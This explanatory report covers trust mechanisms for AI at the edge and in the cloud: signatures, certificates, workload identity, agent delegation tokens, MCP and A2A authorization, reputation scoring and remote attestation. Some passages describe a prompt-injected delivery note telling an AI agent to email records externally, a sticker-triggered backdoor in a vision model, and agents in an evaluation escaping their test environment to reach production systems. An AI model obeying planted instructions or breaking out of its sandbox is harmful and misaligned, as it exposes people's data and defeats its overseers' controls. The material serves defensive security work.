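# Trust between AI applications, their users and the machines they run on in cloud and edge computing

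## Who has to trust whom, and on what evidence

In computer security, trusting a component means relying on it in a way that lets its failure do harm. This matters for AI because many AI applications now run across several machines that belong to different people. Some of the work happens in the cloud, in data centres whose owners rent out computing over the internet, and some happens at the edge, on computers close to where the data is produced, such as a phone, a camera, a car or the small box that connects a shop's equipment to the network. Outside developers often supply the models on these edge devices. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does, and nobody can tell from the weights how it will behave in every case.

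Each part of such an application therefore keeps receiving requests, model files and answers from parts it does not control, and it has to accept or refuse each one.

### Trust and trustworthiness

NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US standards institute, defines trust as a belief that something will meet certain expectations. Unlike the everyday word, the technical term implies no approval, so a shopkeeper trusts the lock on the door whether or not the lock is any good. Trustworthiness is the demonstrated ability to meet those expectations, including under attack, which means there must be evidence for it. People can trust something without that evidence, and NIST counts such trust as a significant contributor to risk.

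Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) make nearly the same distinction in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. They define trust as a choice that one party makes about another system, and trustworthiness as a quality of that system that can inform the choice. "Choice" suits machines better than "belief", because a computer has no beliefs about other machines and accepts some of them under a policy that somebody wrote.

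Trust can also be partial. IETF's *Attestation Results* (2026) quotes a 2021 US executive order that calls for trust in proportion to how trustworthy and transparent the infrastructure is. A machine with weak evidence, for example, might get limited access rather than none.

The 2021 breach of the security company Verkada shows what can happen when customers trust a provider without evidence. Hackers reached 150,000 live customer cameras, along with audio recordings, physical addresses and Wi-Fi credentials. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) attribute the breach to a lack of basic protections such as unique, complex passwords and encryption of customer data. Running the AI on the cameras did not keep the footage safe, because the cameras depended on the company's network. The customers trusted Verkada in the full technical sense, meaning that it was able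 to harm them, as it did in this breach.

The computer scientist Peter Neumann, whom NIST quotes, also says that measures of trustworthiness are meaningful only if the requirements are well defined and reasonably complete, and if someone can evaluate them accurately. Checking that a file is byte for byte the one the developer released easily meets these conditions, but checking that a model recognises theft reliably and treats customers fairly barely meets them. Most tools in this field perform checks like the first, and it is easy to mistake their results for an answer about the model's reliability and fairness.

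### A shop, a gateway and somebody else's model

In a hypothetical small supermarket chain, each shop has cameras over its self-checkout tills and a gateway, a computer in the back room that processes the pictures. The gateways download a vision model, trained by an outside developer, from a hub such as Hugging Face, a site that stores and redistributes models from many developers. The model flags items that pass the till unscanned, and the gateway sends a record of each flag to a cloud service. When the model has low confidence in its result for a picture, the gateway queries a larger model in the cloud. A shop assistant sees the flag on a screen and decides whether to walk over.

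The developer, or publisher, gives away a basic version of the model and sells a better one in encrypted form. Paying customers get the decryption key.

| Party | What it has to decide | What a wrong decision can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Which gateways may have the key to the paid model | Copies of the weights in a rival's hands |
| Hub | Whether an upload really comes from the publisher, and whether to keep offering it | A tampered file on every downloader's machine |
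| Cloud operator | Whether a message really comes from one of the chain's gateways, running the expected software | False records, or a stranger's usage on the chain's bill |
| Device owner (the chain) | Which publishers, hubs and cloud services its gateways should accept | Liability for everything the gateways then do |
| Device (the gateway) | Whether to start this program, load this model file, send pictures to this server | Missed thefts, or customers' images sent to an impostor |
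| User (the assistant) | Whether to act on a flag | An innocent customer accused |

The gateway's row differs from the others because the chain writes down the gateway's decisions in advance and software carries them out without supervision. The assistant has the least evidence of anyone in the table, because a line on a screen doesn't show which model produced it.

While the chain worries about the publisher's file, the publisher also worries about the chain. For example, Birkholz and colleagues list the customer among the possible attackers when they describe a manufacturer protecting a model on devices it has sold.

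### Digests, keys, signatures and certificates

The downloaded file has passed through the hub and several networks, so the gateway must verify that it is the file the publisher released. It cannot do this by direct comparison because it has no other copy.

A hash function avoids this problem by computing a short string of fixed length, the digest, from a file of any size. The digest serves as a fingerprint because any change to the file changes the digest. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, which programs usually print as 64 characters. Its digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while its digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

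Different files with the same digest must exist, since there are more possible files than digests, but a digest still offers protection because such files are so hard to find. An attacker who wants a second file to match a given 256-bit digest should need around 2^256 attempts. An attacker who can choose both files needs only about 2^128, which is still far out of reach. This easier attack matters when a dishonest publisher wants to give an auditor one file and customers a different one with the same digest.

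A digest helps only if it reached the gateway by a safe route. If the hub publishes it next to the download link, an intruder on the hub can replace both the file and the digest, and the gateway's check will still pass.

Digital signatures close that hole. The publisher generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it, and working out the private key from the public one should be infeasible. The scheme then has two operations:

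- signature = Sign(private key, digest of the released file)
- yes or no = Verify(public key, digest of the received file, signature)

The gateway computes its own digest of the received file and checks the signature against it. The intruder on the hub can still alter the file, but cannot produce a valid signature for the altered version without the private key.

The gateway must then know that the public key is genuine. If it also fetched that key from the hub, the intruder could have replaced it and signed the bad file with the matching private key. The usual remedy is a certificate, a statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks such names, signs it. The gateway verifies the signature with the authority's public key, which may come in a certificate from a higher authority. It checks each certificate in this chain until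 it reaches a key it already holds.

Engineers call that last key a trust anchor. Birkholz and colleagues describe an anchor as a public key paired with data that limits what its owner may vouch for. One anchor could cover only vision models, and another only operating-system updates. An anchor is trusted without a further signature. Somebody installed it, at the factory or when the gateway was set up, and every later check depends on that person having installed it correctly.

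Trust also depends on the mathematics behind cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies have nevertheless brought forward by several years their own move to post-quantum cryptography, to the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the US National Security Agency has told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up the same move.

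According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use ECDSA P-256, a common signature method, on 15 March 2027. Google cites "increased urgency" but doesn't tie the date to a particular flaw. Chrome can change its rules with an update, but a gateway may be unable to replace a P-256 trust anchor that its maker built into permanent memory, so this migration will probably go more slowly at the edge.

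Authorities can also fail because their private keys are compromised. A security researcher reported to Google that this had happened to keys associated with eight subordinate authorities of eMudhra, a certificate issuer. Anyone with such a key can issue certificates in other people's names, and the signatures on them will be mathematically valid.

### What a valid signature proves

If the vision model passes the gateway's check, the chain has good evidence for one claim, that someone signed these exact bytes with the private key belonging to the publisher's certificate. This rules out a corrupted download and interference by the intruder on the hub.

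A valid signature doesn't prove that the publisher signed the file, because a thief who has copied the publisher's private key can produce one too. It also doesn't prove that the file is current. If the publisher released a flawed version last spring and fixed it in the summer, the spring signature still verifies, and an attacker can serve the old file until the publisher or another party in the chain of trust revokes it.

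The larger gap is that a signature verifies the identity of a model file but not how the model behaves. Suppose someone slipped doctored pictures into the training data so that the model ignores any item with a small yellow sticker on it. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The publisher, unaware of the backdoor, tests the model on ordinary pictures, is satisfied with the results and signs the file. The signature is genuine, but the model still ignores items with the sticker. Oesch and colleagues make the general point that an officially released model can still contain a backdoor.

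The check also ends once the file passes, so an intruder who controls the gateway's operating system can have the gateway verify the good file and then load a different one.

### Why the edge moves the work

If the chain had rented everything from a cloud provider, it would have done very little of this checking itself. Microsoft's September 2026 post *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* explains that in the cloud, separate companies own the hardware, the platform and the weights, and each answers for its part. At the edge, the customer operates much more of the system, so it makes decisions that cloud providers used to make. The chain, whose expertise is in groceries, now has to judge whether a gateway's firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine, is genuine.

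The publisher is also worse off, because its weights have moved from a data centre with guards and several layers of network security to a box in the back room that a cleaner, a burglar or the chain's own technician can pick up. Oesch and colleagues describe attacks that someone holding a device may attempt, including reading its storage, using its debugging connectors and measuring the power its chip draws.

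Whether someone trusts a machine can depend solely on who has it. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device on one's own secure premises may count as trusted while devices owned by others would not. So the chain, which is worried about outsiders, can reasonably accept a gateway, while the publisher, which is worried about the chain, refuses the same gateway on the same evidence.

NIST also warns that reusing a component may violate the assumptions behind an earlier judgement that it was trustworthy. A publisher who tested the vision model on its own locked servers has evidence about the model on those servers, but the shop is a different environment. The shop can also lose its internet connection, and until it is restored the gateway cannot learn that someone has withdrawn a key or a model. For such cases, Microsoft advises keeping the checks and their enforcement on the device, and postponing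 risky operations if the hardware cannot supply acceptable evidence.

### The runtime question and the component question

Microsoft wants two questions answered before anyone releases weights, keys or data to a machine. The runtime question is whether the platform is acceptable, meaning the hardware, the firmware, the operating system and the program that executes the model. The evidence comes from remote attestation, in which a machine proves to a distant party what software it started. The component question is whether the things loaded onto that platform are acceptable, given who built them and how they arrived. Microsoft counts as components the weights and anything else that shapes the model's behaviour, such as descriptions of the tools it may use and the indexes it searches. The evidence for these is provenance, the record of where a component came from and how its makers produced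 it.

In the IETF's terms, a verifier has to check this evidence against a policy, and a relying party acts on the result. The publisher is the relying party when it decides whether to send a gateway the key to the paid model. It may run the verifier itself or leave that to a specialist.

Suppose a cloud service checks only a gateway's runtime software. The gateway proves that it started the approved operating system and program, but someone has swapped the configuration file that specifies which model the program loads. The gateway therefore runs a poisoned model, and the cloud service still stores its records because the software passed the check.

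Now suppose the chain asks only the component question. The weights are genuine and their history is in order, but an intruder has altered the operating system they run on. The intruder can copy the decrypted weights out of memory, or delete every flag for a particular customer before it reaches the assistant's screen. Checking the model file again would not reveal the intrusion, because the file is unchanged.

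Even with thorough attestation, a verifier needs provenance. A machine can report the digest of every file it loads, including the weights, but a digest only identifies a file. The verifier also needs a list of digests it considers good, and provenance is the reason for putting the vision model's digest on that list.

A record of how the publisher built the model also depends on the machine that wrote it. If malware was running on that machine, the record is of little use, and a signature may not reveal the problem. Microsoft therefore treats the build system as another runtime whose evidence must be checked, and traces that evidence back to hardware the verifier accepts. The evidence ends there, so the supermarket chain relies on a chip manufacturer it has never dealt with. If that manufacturer has made a mistake, all the checks that depend on its hardware can still pass.

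A machine that was in order when the shop opened may not be by noon, so Microsoft's design releases keys and weights on a lease that lapses when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. Even a genuine model on a sound machine can be steered by its inputs, so the design also puts a separate piece of ordinary software, with a fixed list of permitted actions, between the model and anything it can affect. In the shop, the model could put a flag on the assistant's screen but could not lock the doors. Microsoft presents the design as a pattern to follow and gives no measurements of how well it works.

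## How services, devices and AI agents identify each other

A gateway's evidence is of little use until the cloud service can identify which gateway sent it. The gateway also needs to identify the cloud service, because it is about to send customers' pictures to a machine for which it has only an internet address.

### A connection with two certificates

When someone opens a bank's website, only the bank presents a certificate, and the customer logs in later with a password. The protocol underneath is Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts most web traffic. Machines often use a variant called mutual TLS, in which both ends present certificates. In the current version, TLS 1.3, the gateway connects to the chain's cloud service like this:

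1. The gateway sends a random number and a temporary public key that it has generated for this connection alone.
2. The cloud service replies with a random number and a temporary public key of its own. Each side combines its temporary private key with the other side's public one, and both arrive at the same secret, which never crosses the network. From here on they encrypt everything with keys derived from that secret.
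3. The service sends its certificate and asks for the gateway's. It also signs a digest of all the messages so far, using the private key that belongs to its certificate.
4. The gateway follows the certificate's chain to a trust anchor it holds, checks the name and the expiry date, and verifies the signature.
5. The gateway sends its own certificate and its own signature over the messages, and the service makes the same checks.

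Anybody can copy a certificate, so the proof of identity comes mainly from the signatures, which only the holder of the private key can produce. The signatures cover random numbers generated fresh for each connection, so an attacker cannot reuse signatures recorded from an earlier one.

JumpCloud's *What is SPIFFE/SPIRE SVIDs for Agents?* describes a database that checks the signature and expiry date on the caller's certificate and then allows the connection. A real service also needs a rule for which records each caller may read. Without one, any caller with a valid certificate can read everything.

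Mutual TLS also identifies only the two ends of a single connection. If an intermediate server decrypts the gateway's call, the services behind that server cannot identify the gateway that made it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources on identity for AI systems, describes a remedy from an early draft submitted to the IETF. The caller attaches a token to each request and signs the request's address and time, plus a one-off number, with its own key, so that later services can verify the original caller directly.

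### An identity that lasts an hour

The program that uploads the shop's flags needs a private key and a certificate before it can do any of this. An administrator could copy them into a configuration file, where they might stay for years. Anyone who read the file could pose as the program.

SPIFFE, an open standard, replaces such files with short-lived workload identities, credentials issued to a running program. The program gets a name such as spiffe://grocer.example/shop-12/uploader, and the credential can be an ordinary certificate with that name in it. SPIRE is software that issues these credentials. It has a central server, which signs the certificates, and a helper on each machine. (The documentation calls the helper an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI agents.)

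An administrator first registers the program with the server, listing properties the helper can use to recognise it, such as the user account it runs under and its location on disk. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the next steps on a machine rented from Amazon. The helper obtains an identity document from Amazon and passes it to the server, which checks with Amazon that the document is genuine. If it is, the server gives the helper its own certificate. The helper then connects to the server over mutual TLS, fetches the list of programs registered for its machine, and has the server sign a certificate for each.

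When the upload program starts, it requests its own identity from the helper without presenting a password. The helper queries the operating system to identify the calling process, looks up that process's properties, compares them with the registered ones and returns the matching certificate. The program therefore needs no stored secret to get its first credential.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists a default lifetime of one hour for these certificates and 24 hours for the server's signing key. A thief who copies a program's key therefore has little time to use it. But the short lifetime suits a data centre better than a shop, because a gateway that loses its internet connection for an afternoon will have expired credentials when it reconnects, including the helper's.

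The helper also has to trust the operating system's information about the calling process. An intruder who controls the operating system can make any program appear to be the uploader.

### A key from the factory

A cloud provider cannot confirm the identity of a gateway in a shop's back room, so SPIRE accepts other proof. An installer can enter a join token, which is a secret that works once, or the gateway can use a private key in a security chip such as a Trusted Platform Module.

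The factory sets up the second kind of proof. The chip holds a key pair and never releases the private key, and the manufacturer signs a certificate that links the public key to the device's serial number. When the gateway first connects from the shop, the chain's enrolment server sends it a fresh random number, which the chip signs. The server checks that the certificate traces back to the manufacturer and uses the public key in it to verify the chip's signature.

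This proves only that the manufacturer made the device at the other end, and the manufacturer sells the same gateway to other customers. The server therefore looks for the serial number in the chain's purchase records. If it finds the number, it issues a second certificate in the chain's name for the gateway's daily work. IEEE 802.1AR, an industry standard for device identity, calls the factory's certificate an initial identifier and the owner's a local identifier. The chain can cancel the local identifier when it sells the gateway, but the initial one lasts as long as the chip.

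Anyone who steals the gateway also gains its identity. An intruder who takes over its operating system gains it too, without removing the device, because the chip may sign whatever that system passes to it. To rule this out, the chain must include proof of what software the machine is running, which a device key alone cannot provide.

### Deciding on each request

Many organisations used to decide whether to trust a request mainly by where it came from. A firewall surrounded the company network, and a machine inside it could reach most of what was there. An intruder who broke into one badly protected till could then reach the payroll system. The Jericho Forum publicised the case against this design in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later named the alternative zero trust.

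*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST guide SP 800-207, defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate access decisions on each request, granting only the permissions the task needs, while assuming the network is already compromised. It compares the older approach to network security to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted throughout the boarding area. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource, so that fewer people and machines share the space behind it.

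Suppose the gateway in shop 12 sends the records service a request at three in the morning for last month's flags from every shop. A policy enforcement point in front of the service holds the request. A policy engine evaluates the gateway's certificate, installed software versions and usual behaviour, along with the hour, and applies the chain's rules. The rules let a gateway add its own flags but not read those of other shops, so the engine denies the request, even though it came from the chain's own network. A policy administrator then signals the enforcement point to keep the connection closed.

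Checking access "per request" is partly an ideal, because under the guide's principles access is granted per session and the check on the requester may have happened "sometime recently". If an intruder takes over a gateway mid-session, the gateway keeps its access until the next check, so the chain has to weigh session length against the load and delay of checking more often. The engine is also a tempting target, because whoever controls it can grant access to everything. NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators on example systems, which it describes in *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*.

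### Agents that act for somebody

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses the next step and carries it out by calling tools, such as a database or a mail server. Suppose a manager at the chain asks an agent to find out why losses at shop 12 have risen. The agent needs some of the manager's access to the records, but it should not have the manager's power to approve refunds.

The easy way to give the agent access is to share the manager's login, but then the records service can't tell the agent from the manager. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% used shared keys for them.

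A delegated access token identifies the manager and the agent separately. An access token is a string that a service accepts in place of a password. Under OAuth, the usual standard, an authorization server issues it for a limited time and set of permissions. The agent presents its own credential together with the manager's token, and the authorization server returns a new token. Its "sub" field identifies the manager, and its "act" field identifies the agent acting on the manager's behalf. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, another exchange can nest one "act" field inside another.

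AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity software for agents, includes a sample of such a token. The sample token names a user and two agents, includes the number of one task, and permits one action, restarting a particular payment service. It also contains the fingerprint of a key, so a thief would need the matching private key to use it, whereas an ordinary "bearer" token works for anyone who holds it. AGNTCY does not yet issue tokens like the sample.

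Each handover should narrow the permissions. This is hard to enforce across companies because services name their permissions differently. A computer can't determine whether one firm's "audit" permission is narrower than another's "read records" unless somebody has written down how they compare.

### What the agent protocols check

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Developers download its main software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the release post for its July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Authorization is optional in that revision (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). When a tool server on the web uses it, the application first sends a request without a token, and the server rejects the request and points to the authorization server it relies on.

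The application then identifies itself to that authorization server, preferably with a web address that leads to a file describing the application. This shows that the application belongs to whoever controls the address. The user approves the request in a browser, and the authorization server returns a one-time code, which the application exchanges for an access token issued only for that tool server. The tool server must reject tokens issued for any other server, and it must not pass the tokens it receives to other services. Otherwise, the operator of a dishonest weather tool could take a token meant for that tool and try to use it to access the chain's records.

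The July revision also addresses mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who runs one authorization server tricks the application into sending that server a code issued by an honest one. The honest server should now include its name in the reply, and the application must compare that name with the one it recorded at the start.

These rules help less on an edge device. When a tool runs as a local program that exchanges text directly with the application, developers should, under the standard, take credentials from the program's environment instead. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that the descriptive file cannot by itself stop impersonation when the application receives its replies at a local address on the user's computer.

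Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for agents that hand work to other agents. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026, and over 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). An agent can publish a card, a file at a fixed place on its website that lists its skills, its address and the login methods it accepts. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), an attacker can abuse these cards by copying a trusted one and changing only the address, or by hiding instructions in the descriptions, which the other agent's model will read.

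A publisher can sign the card. The receiving program puts the card's text into a standard form before verifying the signature, so that spacing and field order don't matter. The signature's header can also include an address for fetching the key, but using that key is no safer than taking a publisher's key from the hub. As *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes, the operator still has to decide whose keys to accept.

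A caller identifies itself to an A2A agent with ordinary web credentials, such as an OAuth token or an API key, and the A2A message itself carries no proof of identity. If a job needs more authority than the agent has, the agent can pause and pass a request for approval up the chain until it reaches a person. A2A does not define what that approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. The request for work is also free text with no field for the skill the caller wants, so a policy engine between the caller and the agent has no fixed skill name to look up in its rules.

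### The right agent with the wrong instructions

Suppose the agent looking into shop 12 opens a supplier's delivery note, to which somebody has added an instruction for any AI that reads it to email the flag records to an outside address. The model receives both the manager's request and the delivery note as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the manager's instructions from those in the note. If it follows the added instruction, every identity check still passes, because the agent's certificate is valid, its token is current, and the manager did authorise it to read those records.

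This attack is called prompt injection. Otsuka and colleagues stress that the hijacked agent's credentials stay valid throughout, and that nothing in the identity system detects the change of control. Microsoft points out that a signature on the delivery note would show only where the note came from.

An agent can exceed its mandate without an attacker. AGNTCY recounts an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents were legitimately assigned to solve a benchmark. They used a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment, got onto the internet and reached production systems at Hugging Face, looking for anything that would help. AGNTCY concludes that an agent's authority should be limited to its task and end when the task does. This would have narrowed what the agents could do with their own credentials, but limits on a token don't stop an agent that breaks in through a software flaw.

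Companies have long had the same problem with staff. A clerk with a genuine badge can be fooled by a forged invoice. Firms cannot read the clerk's mind, so they set spending limits and require second signatures. Microsoft's mediator, ordinary software that sits between a model and its tools, applies similar controls to agents. It can limit how often the agent acts, check the details of each action and release a credential only for an action it has approved. Microsoft wants separate approval for anything irreversible. The mediator would stop the email to an outside address if the chain had limited the agent to internal ones, but it would let through a harmful message to an allowed address.

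### The gaps in the 2026 review

Otsuka and colleagues rated ten standards, regulations and guidance documents for use with agents. They called only one entry production-ready, the workload identities of SPIFFE and a related IETF effort, and noted that it does not cover authorization. They also found five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes.

| Gap | What is missing | What covers part of it |
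|---|---|---|
| Intent | A way to tell whether an attacker has hijacked an agent's reasoning | Limits on what the agent may do, enforced while it runs |
| Delegation | Proof, three or four handovers down, of which person authorised an action | Tokens that name the user and one agent |
| Identity integrity | A way to tell one running copy of an agent from another, and to notice a takeover | Credentials tied to hardware, limits on request rates |
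| Oversight | Monitoring and enforcement that don't push staff towards unapproved agents | Tokens tied to a key, immediate notice of withdrawn access |
| Running cost | Checks that stay affordable for very large numbers of agents | Faster proofs, lighter checks where little is at stake |

In the survey the review cites, organisations reported 82% confidence that they could govern their agents, but on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of them. Blocking the rest may not help, because when a company blocks a useful agent, employees tend to run it where the company can't see it.

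Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity for agents needs to be designed from first principles. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues nearly the opposite, that MCP mostly needs to apply established OAuth practice consistently. Tabata's argument is strong on how to establish which server issued a token and for whom, since these are old problems with known solutions. But those solutions don't address the intent gap, and they cover only the first step of delegation. The security vendor Tigera, in *MCP's Auth Hardening*, also lists agent identity, delegation and audit as still outside the MCP standard after the July changes.

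One complaint in the April review was that an agent that logs in to an MCP server gains access to every tool on it. This problem is now less serious because the July revision of MCP puts the name of the requested tool in the header of each web request. Operators can therefore set up a checkpoint in front of the server to allow some tools and refuse others.

### Reputation where nobody is in charge

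Certificates and tokens depend on an authority that both sides accept, but some edge devices share no such authority. For example, independent shops on a high street might let their gateways borrow spare computing power from one another. Each gateway can generate its own key pair so that the others recognise it next time. Nobody vouches for the gateway, but the others can still judge it by its past behaviour.

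A common way to score that conduct is the beta estimate, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail built into a reputation system in 2002. For a gateway with r good and s bad interactions,

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula assumes that the gateway behaves well with a fixed but unknown probability, and that before any interactions every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After r good and s bad interactions, the probability follows a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and the score is the mean of that distribution. A newcomer scores 1/2. One good interaction raises the score to 2/3, whereas the plain percentage of good interactions would already be 100%.

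A gateway with 18 good interactions and 2 bad ones scores 19/22, or 0.86. Ten more bad ones bring it to 19/32, or 0.59.

That is still better than a newcomer's score. If the gateway fails another twenty times, its score falls to 19/52, or 0.37, and its owner can do better by discarding the key and returning with a new one at 0.50. The other shops can respond by giving newcomers a lower starting score. Replacing the 2 in the formula with 5 gives every newcomer 0.20, including honest shops, which may then never get the work that would prove them honest. The shops can also make new identities expensive by requiring a deposit or accepting only keys from a factory-made chip, though the chip brings back a common authority, its manufacturer. John Douceur argued in 2002 that without a central authority one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions.

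False ratings do more damage when the gateways pool their experiences. Fifty invented good reports raise the score of the gateway with 18 good and 12 bad interactions from 0.59 to 69/82, or 0.84, and a rival can lower an honest gateway's score with invented bad reports. AI agents make this easy. Otsuka and colleagues note that an operator can run hundreds of copies of an agent under one identity and use them to inflate the count.

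Each gateway can protect itself from false ratings by giving its own experience the most weight and discounting raters whose earlier reports did not match that experience. It can also require every rating to come with a receipt signed by both parties to the job, which stops outsiders from rating it, but two colluding parties can still sign receipts for jobs that never happened. Ignoring reports that differ from the majority works only while most raters are honest, and an attacker who creates enough identities can outnumber the honest raters.

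A patient attacker can build up a good record and then misbehave, without using false identities or ratings. The formula ignores the order of interactions, so a long good record offsets later misconduct. Suppose the shops give work only to gateways that score at least 0.80. A gateway with 198 good interactions and 2 bad ones scores 0.99, and it can then fail 46 times in a row and still score at least 0.80.

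The usual remedy is to give older interactions less weight. If each new interaction first reduces the earlier counts of good and bad interactions by a tenth, a gateway with a long unbroken record scores 0.92 and falls below 0.80 after two failures. But failures fade too. Even after a long run of nothing but failures, 19 good interactions bring the gateway back above 0.80, and its owner can start misbehaving again. To limit this, the shops can make good conduct fade faster than bad. They can also weight each job by its value, so that a gateway cannot build a high score on trivial work and then exploit it on one important job.

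All of these scores depend on a gateway being able to tell good work from bad. If a borrowed machine returns a wrong but plausible answer, the borrower counts it as good and the score goes up.

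## How a machine proves what software it is running

When the gateway in shop 12 has low confidence in its result for a picture, it queries a larger model in the cloud. The server's certificate identifies the company that runs it, and a reputation score would summarise its past conduct. But neither would change if an administrator at that company had installed a program this morning that copies every customer's picture.

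Remote attestation can expose such a program. As the server starts, it records what it loads in a form that software loaded later cannot rewrite. A protected part of its hardware then signs the record for a remote party.

### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can then start other programs. In measured boot, each stage computes a digest of the next one, called a measurement, before handing control to it. The stage adds this measurement to a register in protected hardware such as a Trusted Platform Module.

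Software cannot write a value of its own choice into the register. It can only extend it:

new = H(old || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the sign || joins two strings end to end. The register holds zeros when the machine powers on. If m1, m2 and m3 are the measurements of the bootloader, the kernel and the program that runs the model, the register ends at

H( H( H(0 || m1) || m2 ) || m3 )

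Changing one byte of the kernel changes m2 and therefore every value computed after it. The order matters too, because H(H(0 || m1) || m2) and H(H(0 || m2) || m1) have different inputs. An extra program adds another round of hashing. The final value therefore corresponds to one sequence of files with specific contents.

If an intruder replaces the kernel, the bootloader measures the false kernel before starting it, so the register is already wrong when the intruder's code first runs. That code can keep extending the register, but to restore the approved value it would have to find a measurement that turns the wrong value into the right one, which is as hard as forging a file to match a given digest. Restarting the machine clears the register, but it also restarts the measuring.

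Measured boot records the software a machine loads for somebody else to judge, so a false kernel can still run. A separate feature, secure boot, prevents this by blocking files that lack an accepted signature. The measured boot record covers only loading, so it stays the same if an attacker exploits a flaw in a running program to alter it in memory.

A single final value is hard to check. If the bootloader, the kernel and the program each have four acceptable versions, there are 64 acceptable final values. Machines therefore usually send the list of individual measurements as well. The checker repeats the hashing over the list, and if the result equals the signed register value, the list is complete and in the right order. The checker can then compare each measurement with the good digests for that component, which requires only 12 digests in total.

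Nothing measures the read-only code that runs first. Its manufacturer vouches for it, and engineers call such a component a root of trust.

Measuring everything on a rented server would include the cloud provider's own operating system and management tools, which a supermarket chain cannot judge. A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces how much has to be measured. It is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can isolate a whole virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. One server can run many of them. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and measures what the provider initially loads into it. The provider can still switch the virtual machine off, but should not be able to read what is inside.

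### From challenge to decision

Birkholz and colleagues' architecture, published by the IETF as RFC 9334, divides attestation into roles. These include the verifier, the relying party and the attester, which is the machine that has to prove what software it is running. An endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the hardware and its signing key. A reference value provider, often the software's maker, supplies the measurements of good versions. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

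With a fresh random number as the challenge, the exchange runs like this:

1. The verifier sends the attester a nonce, a random number for one use.
2. The protected hardware signs the nonce together with the measurements. This signed package is the evidence.
3. The verifier follows the signing key's certificate chain to the manufacturer, checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the reference values under its policy.
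4. The verifier signs an attestation result. The relying party applies its own policy to this result and decides, for example, whether to send the picture.

As in TLS, the fresh number prevents the reuse of old signatures. But it proves only that the hardware signed after the challenge, and the measurements may have been taken when the machine started weeks earlier. A signed timestamp can be used instead of the number, but in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area, where the host could set it back. For large numbers of machines, a distributor can regularly send all parties a new identifier, and each machine includes the latest one in its evidence.

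None of these methods rules out a change just after the evidence is signed. Birkholz and colleagues accept this and leave the maximum age of evidence to each policy.

The verifier also has to grant or withhold something based on the result. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the Trusted Platform Module, points out in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a verifier does nothing for security if it only writes results to a log nobody reads. Mistakes are expensive in an AI data centre, because one wrong signal can make the verifier reject hardware worth millions, and a large training system has almost no spare machines. An operator whose sound machines keep failing the check has a strong reason to loosen the policy.

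### Passport or background check

A relying party can get the verifier's result in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the result.

Cohere, a company that develops language models, uses both routes in one product. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the models run in confidential virtual machines, and the customer runs a small proxy program on its own side. The proxy sends nothing until the check has passed.

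If the servers have AMD processors, the proxy does a background check. It sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence and checks AMD's signature itself. It passes the evidence from the NVIDIA graphics processor to a service run by NVIDIA and verifies the signature on the answer. Then it applies the approved policy to everything. The proxy is therefore both verifier and relying party, which Birkholz and colleagues allow.

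On Intel processors, the virtual machine sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, a verification service that Intel runs, and gets a signed token if the evidence passes. The proxy checks Intel's signature on the token and confirms that the measurements match the policy. A token lasts a few minutes, so the virtual machine has to renew it regularly.

The passport model suits a simple relying party, which needs only the verifier's public key and doesn't have to understand every manufacturer's evidence format. But the result can be some minutes old, and machines can't get a new one while the verifier is unreachable. With a background check, the relying party can request fresh evidence every time, but this takes more work and shows it details that would be useful to an attacker, such as a weak firmware version.

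The routes also differ in whom the customer must trust. On AMD servers, NVIDIA is the only outside verifier the customer depends on. On Intel servers, Intel verifies processors that it made itself. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) present Intel's service as an independent check on Google's cloud, but it is independent only of Google.

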